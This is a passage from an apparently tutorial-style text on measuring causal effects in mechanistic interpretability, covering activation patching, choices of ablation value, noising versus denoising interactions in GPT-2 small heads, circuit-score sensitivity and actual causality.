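The standard deviation measures how far the individual effects typically lie from their mean, so it gives some warning of both problems. The table compares the two examples with a node that has the same effect on every pair.

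| Node | Mean | Mean absolute value | Standard deviation | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps on 3/4 of pairs, hurts on 1/4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Matters for one name in six | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| Same effect on every pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, either because the node's effect is sometimes negative or because it is near zero on most prompts. The mean absolute value distinguishes these cases. It is twice the mean in the first row, so some of the effects there are negative. In the second row it equals the mean, so none are.

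Real heads often look like the first two rows. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' measurements on 1,000 pairs, the standard deviation of the denoising effect exceeds the absolute value of its mean for 22 of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Judging by the reported confidence intervals, the exceptions are the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and the two negative name movers. The same intervals imply that this holds for about 15 of the 26 heads under noising, the kind of replacement defined above.

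Head 9.9 is one of those 15. Its mean effect under noising is 0.29, and the standard deviation works out at about 0.60. If the effects followed a bell curve, the head would hurt on roughly three pairs in ten. Head 5.5, an induction head, has a mean of 1.08 and a standard deviation of about 0.55, so on the same assumption it would hurt on only 2 or 3 pairs in a hundred. "Head 5.5 helps on this task" is therefore a fair description of almost any single prompt, and "head 9.9 helps on this task" is a statement about an average. (The paper doesn't report the shape of the distributions, so these proportions are only a rough guide.)

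Researchers also use averages to judge whole explanations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues test a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter by replacing all the other parts with values from a second prompt and measuring how much the output changes. They average this change over the dataset and call the result the average unexplained effect. They note that this average can be small even if the change is very large on some inputs, which could mean that the network handles those inputs by a different mechanism. They recommend investigating such inputs separately.

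### Estimating the average from a sample

The distribution usually contains far more pairs than anyone can run, so researchers estimate the total effect from a sample. In the search for circuits, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats the effect for one pair as a random variable. Researchers want its mean over the whole distribution, and they estimate that with the mean over their dataset. Méloux and colleagues used exact patching to measure the effect of every arrow in GPT-2 small separately for each sentence of the name task, and found that the effects vary widely between sentences. They conclude that a component's causal effect is "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property".

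That conclusion is right for the effect on a single pair. But for a stated distribution of pairs, the expected effect is a fixed number, however widely the effects on individual pairs vary. Repeating the replacement on the same pair gives the same result, so the variation between pairs is not measurement error.

Only the estimate of the mean is uncertain. If the standard deviation of the single effects is $s$ and the pairs are independent, the standard error of the mean over $N$ pairs is $s/\sqrt{N}$. For head 9.9, with $s$ near 0.60 and $N = 1{,}000$, this gives a 95% interval of 0.29 ± 0.04. With 100 pairs it would be about ± 0.12. A larger sample narrows the interval without reducing how much head 9.9's effect varies from prompt to prompt.

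Small errors in the estimates can still have large consequences, because researchers rank the components and keep only the top ones. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' noising results, heads 10.10, 10.1 and 5.8 rank 20th to 22nd, with mean effects of 0.113, 0.110 and 0.106 and margins of error between 0.011 and 0.020. A researcher who kept the top 20 heads would include only 10.10 of these three, and on another 1,000 pairs might well include one of the others instead. Circuits made of arrows have many more candidates than the 144 heads, so they have many more near-ties.

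Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure how much circuits change from one sample to another. They drew 100 new datasets from their original one with replacement, so some sentences appear several times and others not at all. They repeated the whole search on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of arrows two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. For example, two circuits of 100 arrows with 80 in common score 80/120, or 0.67. They studied three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They also varied the wording of the prompts, the replacement values and the settings of the search. The circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes.

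Part of this instability comes from how researchers score the arrows. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* isolates resampling by drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and keeping different templates apart. It compares a standard scoring method with a new one. Both move the input gradually from the reference prompt to the clean prompt and record the slope of the metric with respect to an activation at each step. The standard method multiplies the average slope by the activation's total change, while the new method multiplies each slope by the activation's change in that step.

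Suppose an activation stays at 0 in the first half of the journey, where the slope is 4, and rises to 1 in the second half, where the slope is 1. The standard score multiplies the average slope by the total change, which gives 2.5 × 1 = 2.5, even though the activation wasn't moving while the slope was 4. The new score multiplies each slope by the change that happened there: 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. With the new method, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as with the standard one, and often more, so some of the variation under resampling came from the estimates. Rewording the prompts also changes the circuits, but the paper finds that the model itself relies on different arrows for different templates, so collecting more prompts of the same kind can't remove that instability.

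### Two meanings of "total effect"

The definition above treats the node as the cause, as Kramár and colleagues do. Goldowsky-Dill, Méloux, Vaidvanathan and their colleagues follow the statistical literature on mediation, which treats the prompt as the cause, so the total effect is $Y(x) - Y(x')$. The two conventions therefore use different names for the same number from activation patching.

| Experiment | Name if the cause is the node | Name if the cause is the prompt |
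|---|---|---|
| Change the whole prompt from $x$ to $x'$ | no standard name | total effect |
| Run $x$, but give $n$ its value from $x'$ | total effect of $n$ | indirect effect through $n$ |

The meaning of "direct effect" also changes. In the earlier graph, with C = 2A and B = 3A + C, let A be the prompt. The prompt's direct effect on B is 3, the part that bypasses C. If the cause is C, its total and direct effects on B are both 2, because C's only path to B is a single arrow.

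Vaidvanathan and colleagues' measurements on GPT-2 small include both kinds of total effect. When they set all 144 heads to their reference values at every position, the logit difference fell by 3.68. The two prompts of a pair differ only in their names and both end in "to", and only heads can carry information about the names to the final position. With every head at its reference value, the model therefore makes exactly the prediction it makes on the reference prompt, so 3.68 is the total effect of changing the prompt. The total effect of head 9.9, which is the prompt's indirect effect through 9.9, is 0.29, or 8% as much.

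Such percentages don't add up like shares of a whole. The individual effects of heads 8.6, 5.5, 7.9 and 8.10 sum to 4.25, or 115% of the total effect of the prompt. Head 5.5 supplies information that the other three use, so the sum counts some of the same influence more than once. A percentage can also be negative, as it is for head 10.7 (−34%).

Dividing by the total effect of the prompt also requires choosing whether to average before or after dividing. Suppose the prompt has total effects of 4 and 0.1 on two pairs, and the indirect effects through a node are 2 and 0.2. The average indirect effect is 54% of the average total effect. Dividing first gives ratios of 50% and 200%, which average 125%, because the second pair's total effect is so small. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* finds the same problem in a common score for circuits, which divides the circuit's response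 to a change of prompt by the full model's response. The worst scores on individual prompts tend to occur where the full model's response is small, so the paper regards most of the variation between prompts in this score as harmless.

A very large denominator can mislead too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues divide the average unexplained effect by the average total effect of the prompt. If a model is usually right and very confident, switching to another prompt while keeping the original answer as the target produces a very large loss. This makes the total effect so large that even a poor hypothesis seems to explain nearly 100% of the behaviour.

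### Measures that don't need a distribution

The average depends on which pairs a researcher includes and how often, so a measure of a node's effect that needs no distribution over pairs would be convenient. There are at least three candidates.

The simplest option is to say that a node has an effect if the effect is nonzero for at least one pair of prompts. This definition doesn't depend on how often each pair comes up, but it excludes almost nothing. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that with the usual components, the metric is a real-analytic function of the residual stream, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near every point. If such a function is constant in one region, however small, it is constant everywhere. Nodes with a path to the output will therefore almost always have some effect on some pair, even if it is only a millionth of a logit. The test would rule out a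 head in the last layer at position 13, which has no path to the prediction at position 14. It also doesn't show whether a particular activation caused a particular output, which depends on what happened on that one prompt.

A second option is the worst case, the largest absolute effect over all pairs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the maximum unexplained effect in a similar way when rare failures matter. A safety test may well need the maximum, since a component that causes a harmful answer once in a million prompts has a negligible mean effect. But the maximum doesn't show how often the largest effect occurs. In the example with $Y = m \cdot n$, it is 1 whether $m$ is −1 on a quarter of the pairs or on one in a million.

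The worst case still depends on which prompts are allowed. If any sequence of tokens is allowed, the maximum may come from gibberish, and an exhaustive search is impossible because a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows more than $10^{65}$ prompts of fourteen tokens. If only prompts from the task are allowed, the researcher has still chosen which prompts the distribution includes, though not their proportions. A sample gives only a lower bound on the maximum, since an untested pair might have a larger effect.

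The last candidate is the gradient of the metric at one prompt, $\partial Y / \partial n$, the rate at which $Y$ changes when $n$ changes very slightly. In the example it equals $m$, so on a single prompt it is either +1 or −1 and contains no information about the prompts on which $m$ has the other sign. For a head's output it is a list of 768 rates, one for each number in the vector. To turn them into one effect, someone has to say in which direction and how far the vector should move. Attribution patching gets this from a reference prompt, and estimates the effect as

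$$e(n; x, x') \approx (n(x) - n(x'))^{\top}\, \frac{\partial Y}{\partial n}\Big|_{n = n(x)}.$$

The estimate therefore needs a pair of prompts. Its advantage is speed, because it scores every node on that pair with only two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates all the gradients.

A gradient estimate can be wrong because the slope at one point may not hold over the whole distance. Kramár and colleagues found this to be a particular problem for attention. If only one key changes, the attention weight on its position follows an S-shaped curve, $w = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ depends on how well the key matches the query. Suppose that $s$ is 8 on the clean prompt and that the key from the reference prompt would lower it to −2. The weight falls from nearly 1 to 0.12, a change of 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at $s = 8$, so multiplying the slope by the distance gives an estimated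 change of only 0.003. Kramár and colleagues correct for this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after them.

Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching for all the arrows of a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates tended to be about twice as large as the true effects. But across three tasks, the estimates were generally better than an earlier method based on exact patching at recovering the circuits that people had found by hand. So a rough estimate can be good enough for choosing candidates even if it doesn't measure their effects well.

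With some metrics, the gradient is uninformative. A common example is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from those of the normal run. It is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so it is at its minimum on the normal run. As Syed and colleagues note, every gradient there is zero, so attribution patching would give every node and arrow a score of zero, however large their effects under real patching.

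## How the replacement value changes the effect

Suppose the metric is the value of one node, $Y = n$, and the node is 9 on the clean prompt. Replacing it with $v$ has an effect of $9 - v$. If $v$ is zero, the effect is 9. If $v$ is the node's mean over many prompts, say 6, the effect is 3, and if $v$ comes from a prompt on which the node is 4, the effect is 5. In a transformer, the choice of $v$ matters even more, because some replacement values put later components into states that no text produces.

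### Kinds of replacement value

Replacing a node's value in order to disable the node is called ablation. The table lists the common replacement values.

| Replacement value | What the experiment measures | Does any prompt produce this value? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | the effect of leaving the node's output out of the sum | rarely for a head, often for a sparse feature |
| Mean over many prompts | the effect of whatever sets this prompt's value apart from the average | usually not |
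| Value from a random prompt | the effect of giving the node a value unrelated to the prompt | yes |
| Value from a matched reference prompt | the effect of the difference between the two prompts | yes |
| Clean value plus random noise | the effect of blurring the value | almost never |
| Constant that does the least damage | the effect of stopping the node from responding to the prompt | not necessarily |

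Zero is the easiest replacement value because it needs no second prompt, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it in its main experiments. But zero is an arbitrary value for a head's output. If a node is 100 on every prompt, later components may depend on that value, and setting it to zero can ruin the model's output. Replacing the node with its mean, which is also 100, would change nothing.

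Replacing a node's value with its mean can give it a value it never takes. For example, if a node is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, its mean is 0. Drawing the value from a random prompt ("resampling") avoids this, but the value may contradict the rest of the run, for instance by carrying the name "Susan" into a sentence about Mary and John. Taking the value from a matched reference prompt reduces such contradictions, because that prompt shares most of its words with the clean prompt. But someone has to construct these pairs, and for many behaviours the prompts have no obvious partners.

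### Missing information and false information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm the output. It deletes information that the clean value carried about the prompt. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or ends up in a state it never reached in training. They want to measure only the deletion, so they look for the constant that does the least damage:

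$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\text{loss}\big(\mathcal{M}(x \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow a)),\; \mathcal{M}(x)\big)\,\big].$$

The loss compares the altered model's predictions with those of the intact model, so it is zero when nothing has changed. If we take minus the loss as the metric, the effect is the loss after the replacement.

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower average loss than $a^*$. If the replacement is drawn at random, its expected loss is an average of the losses of the constants that might be drawn, and that average can't be lower than the loss of the best constant. For example, suppose a node is 4, 5 or 9 on three equally likely prompts, the output equals the node, and the loss is the squared error. The constants 4, 5 and 9 have average losses of 8.67, 5.67 and 13.67, so resampling, which picks one of them at random, has an average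 loss of 9.33. The best constant is the mean, 6, with a loss of 4.67, while zero has a loss of 40.67. The mean is best here because the output is linear in the node and the loss is a squared error. In a real transformer, the mean usually isn't the best constant.

Li and Janson found $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean. They compared the replacement values for attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the name task. For the median component, the table's middle column gives the loss under the optimised constant as a percentage of the loss under each other method. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components agrees with the ranking from matched reference prompts, where 1 means complete agreement.

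| Replacement value | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over the task's prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random prompt from the task | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over reference prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Matched reference prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimised constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, setting the output to zero does about nine times as much damage as setting it to the optimised constant. Li and Janson attribute all of the excess to false information, since the optimised constant contains no more information about the prompt than zero does. This is a good reason not to take a large effect under zeroing as a sign that the node carried a lot of information.

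However, researchers sometimes introduce false information on purpose. For example, they may copy an activation from "Mary gave the bag to" into "John gave the bag to" to test whether the model then treats Mary as the giver. An optimised constant can't answer this question, because it measures how much the model depends on the node varying with the prompt, not what that variation means.

### When no prompt produces the value

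Grant and colleagues use a small network to show how an unnatural value can give the expected result for the wrong reason. The network calculates three units from an activation of four numbers. Each unit is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. The network chooses class A if the three units add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise.

The class A activations are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, with totals of 0.25 and 0.5. The class B activations are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, both with a total of 0. To turn B into A, an experimenter adds the difference between the two class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to each class B activation. The totals become 0.5 and 0.25, so the network now chooses A both times. But in the first case the whole 0.5 comes from the third unit, which is zero on all four natural activations, so the network chooses A through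 a computation it doesn't use for real members of A.

Averaging alone can also give a misleading effect in this network. The mean of the two class A activations is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, and its total is 0. Replacing either class A activation with this mean would therefore change the answer to B, even though no class B activation went into the mean.

Such side effects can stay hidden. In an extended version of the network, one more number describes the context. The same replacement gives class A in most contexts, but in a narrow range it gives a third class, C, which the natural activations would not produce there. Finding every such case would require testing all contexts.

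As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues take a method that learns which directions of an activation to replace, and add a penalty for replacements that are far from natural activations with the same meaning. On synthetic data, the distance between altered and natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the replacements still worked more than 99% of the time. They warn that a smaller distance makes hidden routes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

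### Noise compared with a changed word

Before this work on unnatural activations, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds strong random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens, the vectors that encode them at the start of the model. The other replaces those tokens with similar ones, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda measured effects by denoising in both cases.

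Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL by restoring five neighbouring MLPs at a time at the last token of the subject. When they corrupted the subject with noise, the effects had a clear peak around layer 16, which matched an earlier claim by Meng and colleagues that models recall facts in the early and middle MLPs. When they swapped in a different subject instead, the peak nearly disappeared. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a changed subject. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, changing a token gave sharper peaks than noise did, so Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that noise always exaggerates the peaks.

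The name task shows more clearly what noise does. On clean prompts, the name movers give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the correct answer, and the name movers attend to it just as strongly. Adding noise to the second "John" instead splits their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, the logit difference reached 1.04 after the name change but only 0.49 after noise. They inserted the same clean outputs in both experiments, so the difference in recovery comes from the state of the rest of the model.

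Noise can reverse the sign of an effect. Head 0.10 normally helps by marking "John" as a repeat, but with noise it appeared to hurt. It is in the first layer, where it reads the noisy embeddings directly, and its usual attention from the second "John" to the first had largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, but recommend changing tokens instead of adding noise wherever possible.

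### Circuit scores

The replacement value matters more when researchers replace most of the model at once. To test a circuit, they usually replace everything outside it and check whether the behaviour persists. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that the resulting scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the replacement method. They conclude that changing the method also changes the task the circuit has to perform.

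In the name task, if the other components have values from a sentence with three unrelated names, they can still supply the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to pick the right one. If the other components are all set to zero, the circuit has to supply that information too.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) confirms this sensitivity to the replacement value in newer models. It uses values from a reference prompt to find circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions. When mean values instead replace everything outside the circuit, one circuit in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B have an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still has 0.92. A circuit's size or score therefore applies only to the kind of replacement used to measure it.

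The replacement value can also create a finding that isn't about the circuits themselves. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits work better on the kind of input from which they were extracted. With resampled values they did, by a small but statistically significant margin in every model. With mean values the advantage wasn't significant in any model, and with zeros it disappeared, reversing in two models. The paper attributes the original advantage to the resampled activations rather than to the circuits being specialised. According to *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), zeroing can also inflate a circuit's score by removing other heads that were interfering with it.

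In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) recommend replacing activations with their means. They studied a transformer that receives data points and writes a formula to fit them. The intact model always had "sin" among its top three choices, but "sin" was never there when they replaced all the components under study with their means over 1,000 equations. It stayed in the top three 24% of the time when they used averages over versions of each equation with other operators in place of the sine, and 70% of the time when they used values from a cosine version. The means also led to smaller circuits for the sine, with 57 components compared with 63 and 69 for the other two methods. They therefore warn against reference prompts that don't suppress the behaviour.

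But the results also show that with values from the cosine version, "sin" was never the model's top prediction. Sine and cosine curves look alike, so it makes sense that a model with cosine activations still ranks "sin" second or third. The cosine version is a poor choice for removing all the model's information about the formula, but it may be a good one for finding what separates a sine from a cosine.

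### Choosing the reference prompt

If a node has the same value on both prompts, replacing one with the other changes nothing, so the effect is exactly zero, whatever the metric:

$$n(x) = n(x') \;\Rightarrow\; Y(x \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x'))) = Y(x).$$

When the replacement value comes from a second prompt, nodes at positions before the first token that differs between the prompts always have an effect of zero. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so these nodes depend only on tokens that the two prompts share. For example, if the original prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the second prompt changes only the second "John" to "Mary", the prompts first differ at position 10. All heads at positions 1 to 9 therefore have zero effect, which is 9 × 144 = 1,296 of the 2,016 nodes, or 64%. With the reference prompt about Alice,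 Tom and Susan, the first difference is at position 2, so only the 144 heads at position 1 must have zero effect for this reason.

The previous-token heads are among the nodes that have no patching effect when only the second "John" changes. Their relevant output is at position 5, just after the first "John", and is the same on both prompts. The model still depends on that output, so replacing it with zero or a mean could have a large effect.

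Nodes at later positions can also have the same value on both prompts. Zhang and Nanda imagine a head that raises the logits of all names. If its output is the same on both prompts, no metric can reveal the head, because the experiment only detects nodes that respond to the difference between the prompts.

Researchers can choose the replacement value to look for a particular kind of information. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", which alters which name is repeated, they detected one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the two names at the start of the sentence, which are the names the model might have to copy, they detected all three with nearly all of their methods. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several such changes.

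Vaidvanathan and colleagues found something similar for the induction heads. Under noising, head 5.5 has the second-largest effect of all 144 heads when the reference prompt contains three new names. When the prompt swaps the two names instead, head 5.5 and the other three induction heads fall out of the top 26. The swapped sentence still repeats a name, so a head that detects repetition has little change to respond to, whereas using three new names removes the repetition.

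The reference prompt also limits which metrics are useful. On a sentence with three new names, the probability of "Mary" is only 0.0005. When Zhang and Nanda denoise a head that suppresses "Mary", this probability can barely fall, so it reveals neither of the two negative name movers. The logit difference has no lower limit and reveals both.

### Noising, denoising and interaction

Even with the same two prompts, noising and denoising can give different effects for one node. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show exactly how the two are related. Let $h$ be the node's output on the clean prompt and $r$ everything else that reaches later layers, which includes the residual stream and the other heads in the same layer. Write $h'$ and $r'$ for the same quantities on the reference prompt. Everything after the node depends only on these two inputs, so we can write the metric as $Y(r, h)$. There are four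 possible runs:

- the clean run, $Y(r, h)$
- the clean run with the node's reference value, $Y(r, h')$
- the reference run with the node's clean value, $Y(r', h)$
- the reference run, $Y(r', h')$.

The two effects are then

$$\text{noising} = Y(r,h) - Y(r,h'), \qquad \text{denoising} = Y(r',h) - Y(r',h').$$

Both compare the node's clean value with its reference value, but noising does so while the rest of the model is in its clean state, and denoising while the rest is in its reference state. Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction:

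$$\text{interaction} = Y(r,h) - Y(r,h') - Y(r',h) + Y(r',h').$$

So the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction, which means the two experiments measure different quantities.

Suppose $Y = m \cdot n$, where $n$ is the node being tested and $m$ is the rest of the model. Both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the reference prompt.

| | $n = 1$ (clean value) | $n = 0$ (reference value) | Effect of $n$ |
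|---|---|---|---|
| $m = 1$ (clean run) | 1 | 0 | noising: 1 |
| $m = 0$ (reference run) | 0 | 0 | denoising: 0 |

The interaction is 1 − 0 = 1, so the whole noising effect depends on $m$ being in its clean state. If either node is enough on its own, as with $Y = m + n - mn$, the noising effect is 0 and the denoising effect is 1, so the interaction is −1. The interaction is positive when the clean state of the rest of the model makes the node more helpful, and negative when it makes the node less helpful.

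The same four runs also break down the total effect of changing the whole prompt:

$$Y(r,h) - Y(r',h') = \text{denoising} + \big[Y(r,h') - Y(r',h')\big] + \text{interaction}.$$

The term in brackets is the prompt's influence on the output when the node stays at its reference value. In the example with $m \cdot n$, the total effect is 1 and consists entirely of interaction, because changing either $m$ or $n$ alone in the reference run leaves the output unchanged.

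### How large the interaction can be

The interaction depends on how far the node's output and the rest of the model move between the two prompts, and on how strongly the metric curves. Write $\delta_M = h - h'$ for the change in the node's output and $\delta_B = r - r'$ for the change in everything else. Because a transformer adds the two together, the metric is a function $\Psi$ of their sum, the residual stream $z$. The sums in the four runs form the corners of a parallelogram $P$ with sides $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

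$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^{\top} \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\, \max_{z \in P}\|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|.$$

Here $\nabla^2 \Psi$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the metric's slope changes, and $\bar{H}$ is the Hessian's average over the parallelogram.

Noising and denoising follow opposite sides of the parallelogram. Each effect is the slope of the metric summed along its side. If the slope is the same on both sides, the effects are equal. If the slope changes from one side to the other, the interaction is the sum of those changes, which second derivatives measure.

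In the example with $m \cdot n$, the node moves by 1 in one direction and the rest moves by 1 in another. The only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one, which is 1 everywhere. The formula therefore gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, as before, and the bound is also 1.

The interaction is zero if the node or the rest of the model doesn't change between the prompts, or if the metric is a plane over the parallelogram. The bound ensures that the interaction is small when the prompts have similar activations, but it can also be small when the activations are different. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched values of six heads in GPT-2 small from clean to reference, the average interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

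### Interactions in real models

To see how much the difference matters, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all of a model's attention heads by average noising effect and again by average denoising effect. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

| Task | Model | Reference prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | singular and plural exchanged | 0.996 |
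| Name task | GPT-2 small | names swapped | 0.919 |
| Continuing with a later year | GPT-2 small | starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| Name task | GPT-2 small | all names resampled | 0.509 |
| Name task | GPT-2 medium | all names resampled | 0.15 |
| Continuing with a later year | GPT-2 XL | starting year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

The two rows for the name task in GPT-2 small differ only in the reference prompts, so the model alone doesn't explain low agreement. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the high values to the similarity of the prompts, which is consistent with their bound.

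A symmetry may also contribute. When the names are swapped, the right answer for one prompt is the wrong answer for the other, so the metric changes sign when the prompts exchange roles. Denoising a pair is then the same calculation as noising that pair in reverse order. If both orders are equally common, the average noising and denoising effects must be equal, even if each pair has a large interaction. In the $m \cdot n$ example, noising gives 1 and denoising gives 0 in one order, and these values swap in the other order, where the metric is $-mn$. Both effects average 0.5, and the interactions of +1 and −1 cancel. A correlation near 1 for such prompts is therefore weak evidence that interactions are small on individual pairs.

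The following heads show how far the two effects can differ when all names are resampled.

| Head | Role | Denoising (rank) | Noising (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |

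Head 9.6 changes from the second most helpful head to the third most harmful, and both measurements can be correct. In a run on three unrelated names, adding its clean output supplies "Mary", which nothing else in that run does. In the clean run, the rest of the model already favours "Mary", and the metric rises slightly when 9.6 loses its clean value. Head 8.6 shows the reverse pattern, because its signal is useless when "Mary" isn't in the prompt.

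Artificial test models rarely have such interactions. Tracr is a compiler that turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can test their methods against a circuit they already know. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked 129 such programs and found that in 99 of them every interaction was smaller than 0.00001. Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own directions of the residual stream, and each step reads only the variables it needs. A node and the rest of the model can interact only if a later step combines them, for instance by comparing two counts. A method for finding circuits can therefore do well on these programs without being tested on the kind of interactions that change the ranking of heads in GPT-2.

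### Whether to remove the interaction or report it

The argument for removing the interaction is that the number in a statement like "head 9.9 contributes 0.294" depends partly on what the rest of the model is doing, even though the statement seems to describe only the head. Describing each part independently of the others requires controlling for this. The simplest way is to use the denoising effect, which leaves out the interaction term. But this effect is also measured in a particular state of the model, the reference state, where many important heads lack the inputs they need, so a ranking by denoising leaves out nearly all of the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads.

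Another way is to choose reference prompts that keep the interaction small. The two rankings then agree, but with swapped names both omit the induction heads. Controlling for every state of the other components would avoid both problems, but a modern model has far too many combinations to test.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the interaction as a result in its own right. They compare it with a medical study in which drinking alcohol appeared to cause infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people but to prevent it in older ones. An average over both groups would hide this difference, which is what a doctor most needs to know. In GPT-2 small, the interaction is negative for most name movers and their backups, and positive for the heads that support them.

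The sign of a head's interaction isn't always enough to identify its role. The negative name movers have positive interactions, as the supporting heads do, even though they hurt the answer rather than help it. Telling such cases apart also requires the denoising effect, and sometimes tests on groups of heads.

Reporting the interaction seems the better choice, because it keeps information that either effect alone would lose and takes little compute. For one pair of prompts and 144 heads, noising takes 146 forward passes, including the two ordinary runs, and adding denoising brings the total to 290. The replacement value must come from a reference prompt, because the interaction is undefined for a mean or an optimised constant, which has no matching run to supply $r'$.

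## Whether a particular activation caused a particular output

Noising and denoising measure what happens when someone changes a node's value. Researchers often want to know instead what caused the output of a finished run, such as whether the vector head 9.9 produced at position 14 is the reason the model answered "Mary". Even an exact measurement of the head's effect doesn't always settle this, because the model may reach the same answer by another route without that vector. Courts face the same problem when one fire burns down a house that a second fire would have destroyed anyway.

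### Claims about variables and claims about events

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, while "David got cancer last year because he had smoked for 30 years" is about a particular event. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the term "actual causality" for claims of the second kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* also separates claims about variables, such as how novocaine affects sensation, from claims about events, such as droughts and car crashes.

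"Head 9.9 at position 14 affects the logit difference" is a claim about a variable, while "the output of head 9.9 at position 14 caused the answer 'Mary' on this prompt" is a claim about one of that variable's values. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, associate claims about variables with looking ahead to what could change an outcome, and claims about values with looking back at a scenario whose facts are all known.

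The philosopher James Woodward defines several causal relations between variables in terms of interventions. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. In the definition Marcellesi quotes, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while all other variables are held fixed at some value. One such intervention is enough in both cases, and nobody has to carry it out.

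Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, illustrates these relations with five simple neurons that either fire (1) or don't (0):

$$D = C, \qquad B = A(1 - C), \qquad E = B + D - BD.$$

Neuron C makes D fire, and D makes E fire. Neuron A makes B fire unless C fires and blocks B. B's firing is also enough to make E fire. Suppose A and C both fire. Then D and E fire, but B does not. If someone silences C, D no longer fires, but B does, so E still fires.

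On an occasion when A and C both fire, no intervention on C changes E. C is still a total cause of E, because when A doesn't fire, E fires only if C does. On Woodward's account, C's firing is also an actual cause of E's firing on that occasion, even though E would have fired without it.

David Lewis's 1973 theory of causation, the starting point for most later work, begins with dependence between events. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) quotes him as saying that E depends on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. E's firing doesn't depend on C's in this sense. Lewis held, however, that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, and that a chain of dependences is also sufficient. Here D depends on C, and E depends on D because silencing D alone leaves B blocked, so C is a cause of E on Lewis's theory.

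### How the two kinds of claim come apart

A node with a large average effect can have no effect on a particular prompt, for instance when its clean and reference values are equal. The node's value may still have mattered on that prompt. Halpern and Pearl discuss claims that name an alternative, such as "Susan's running *rather than walking* to music class caused her fall". A patch tests a claim of this form, so there is nothing to test when the two values are equal. Hall suggests using the default state as the alternative. If Suzy hadn't thrown a rock, for example, she would have been standing there doing nothing. A head has no such default state, so a claim about its output has to specify the alternative value.

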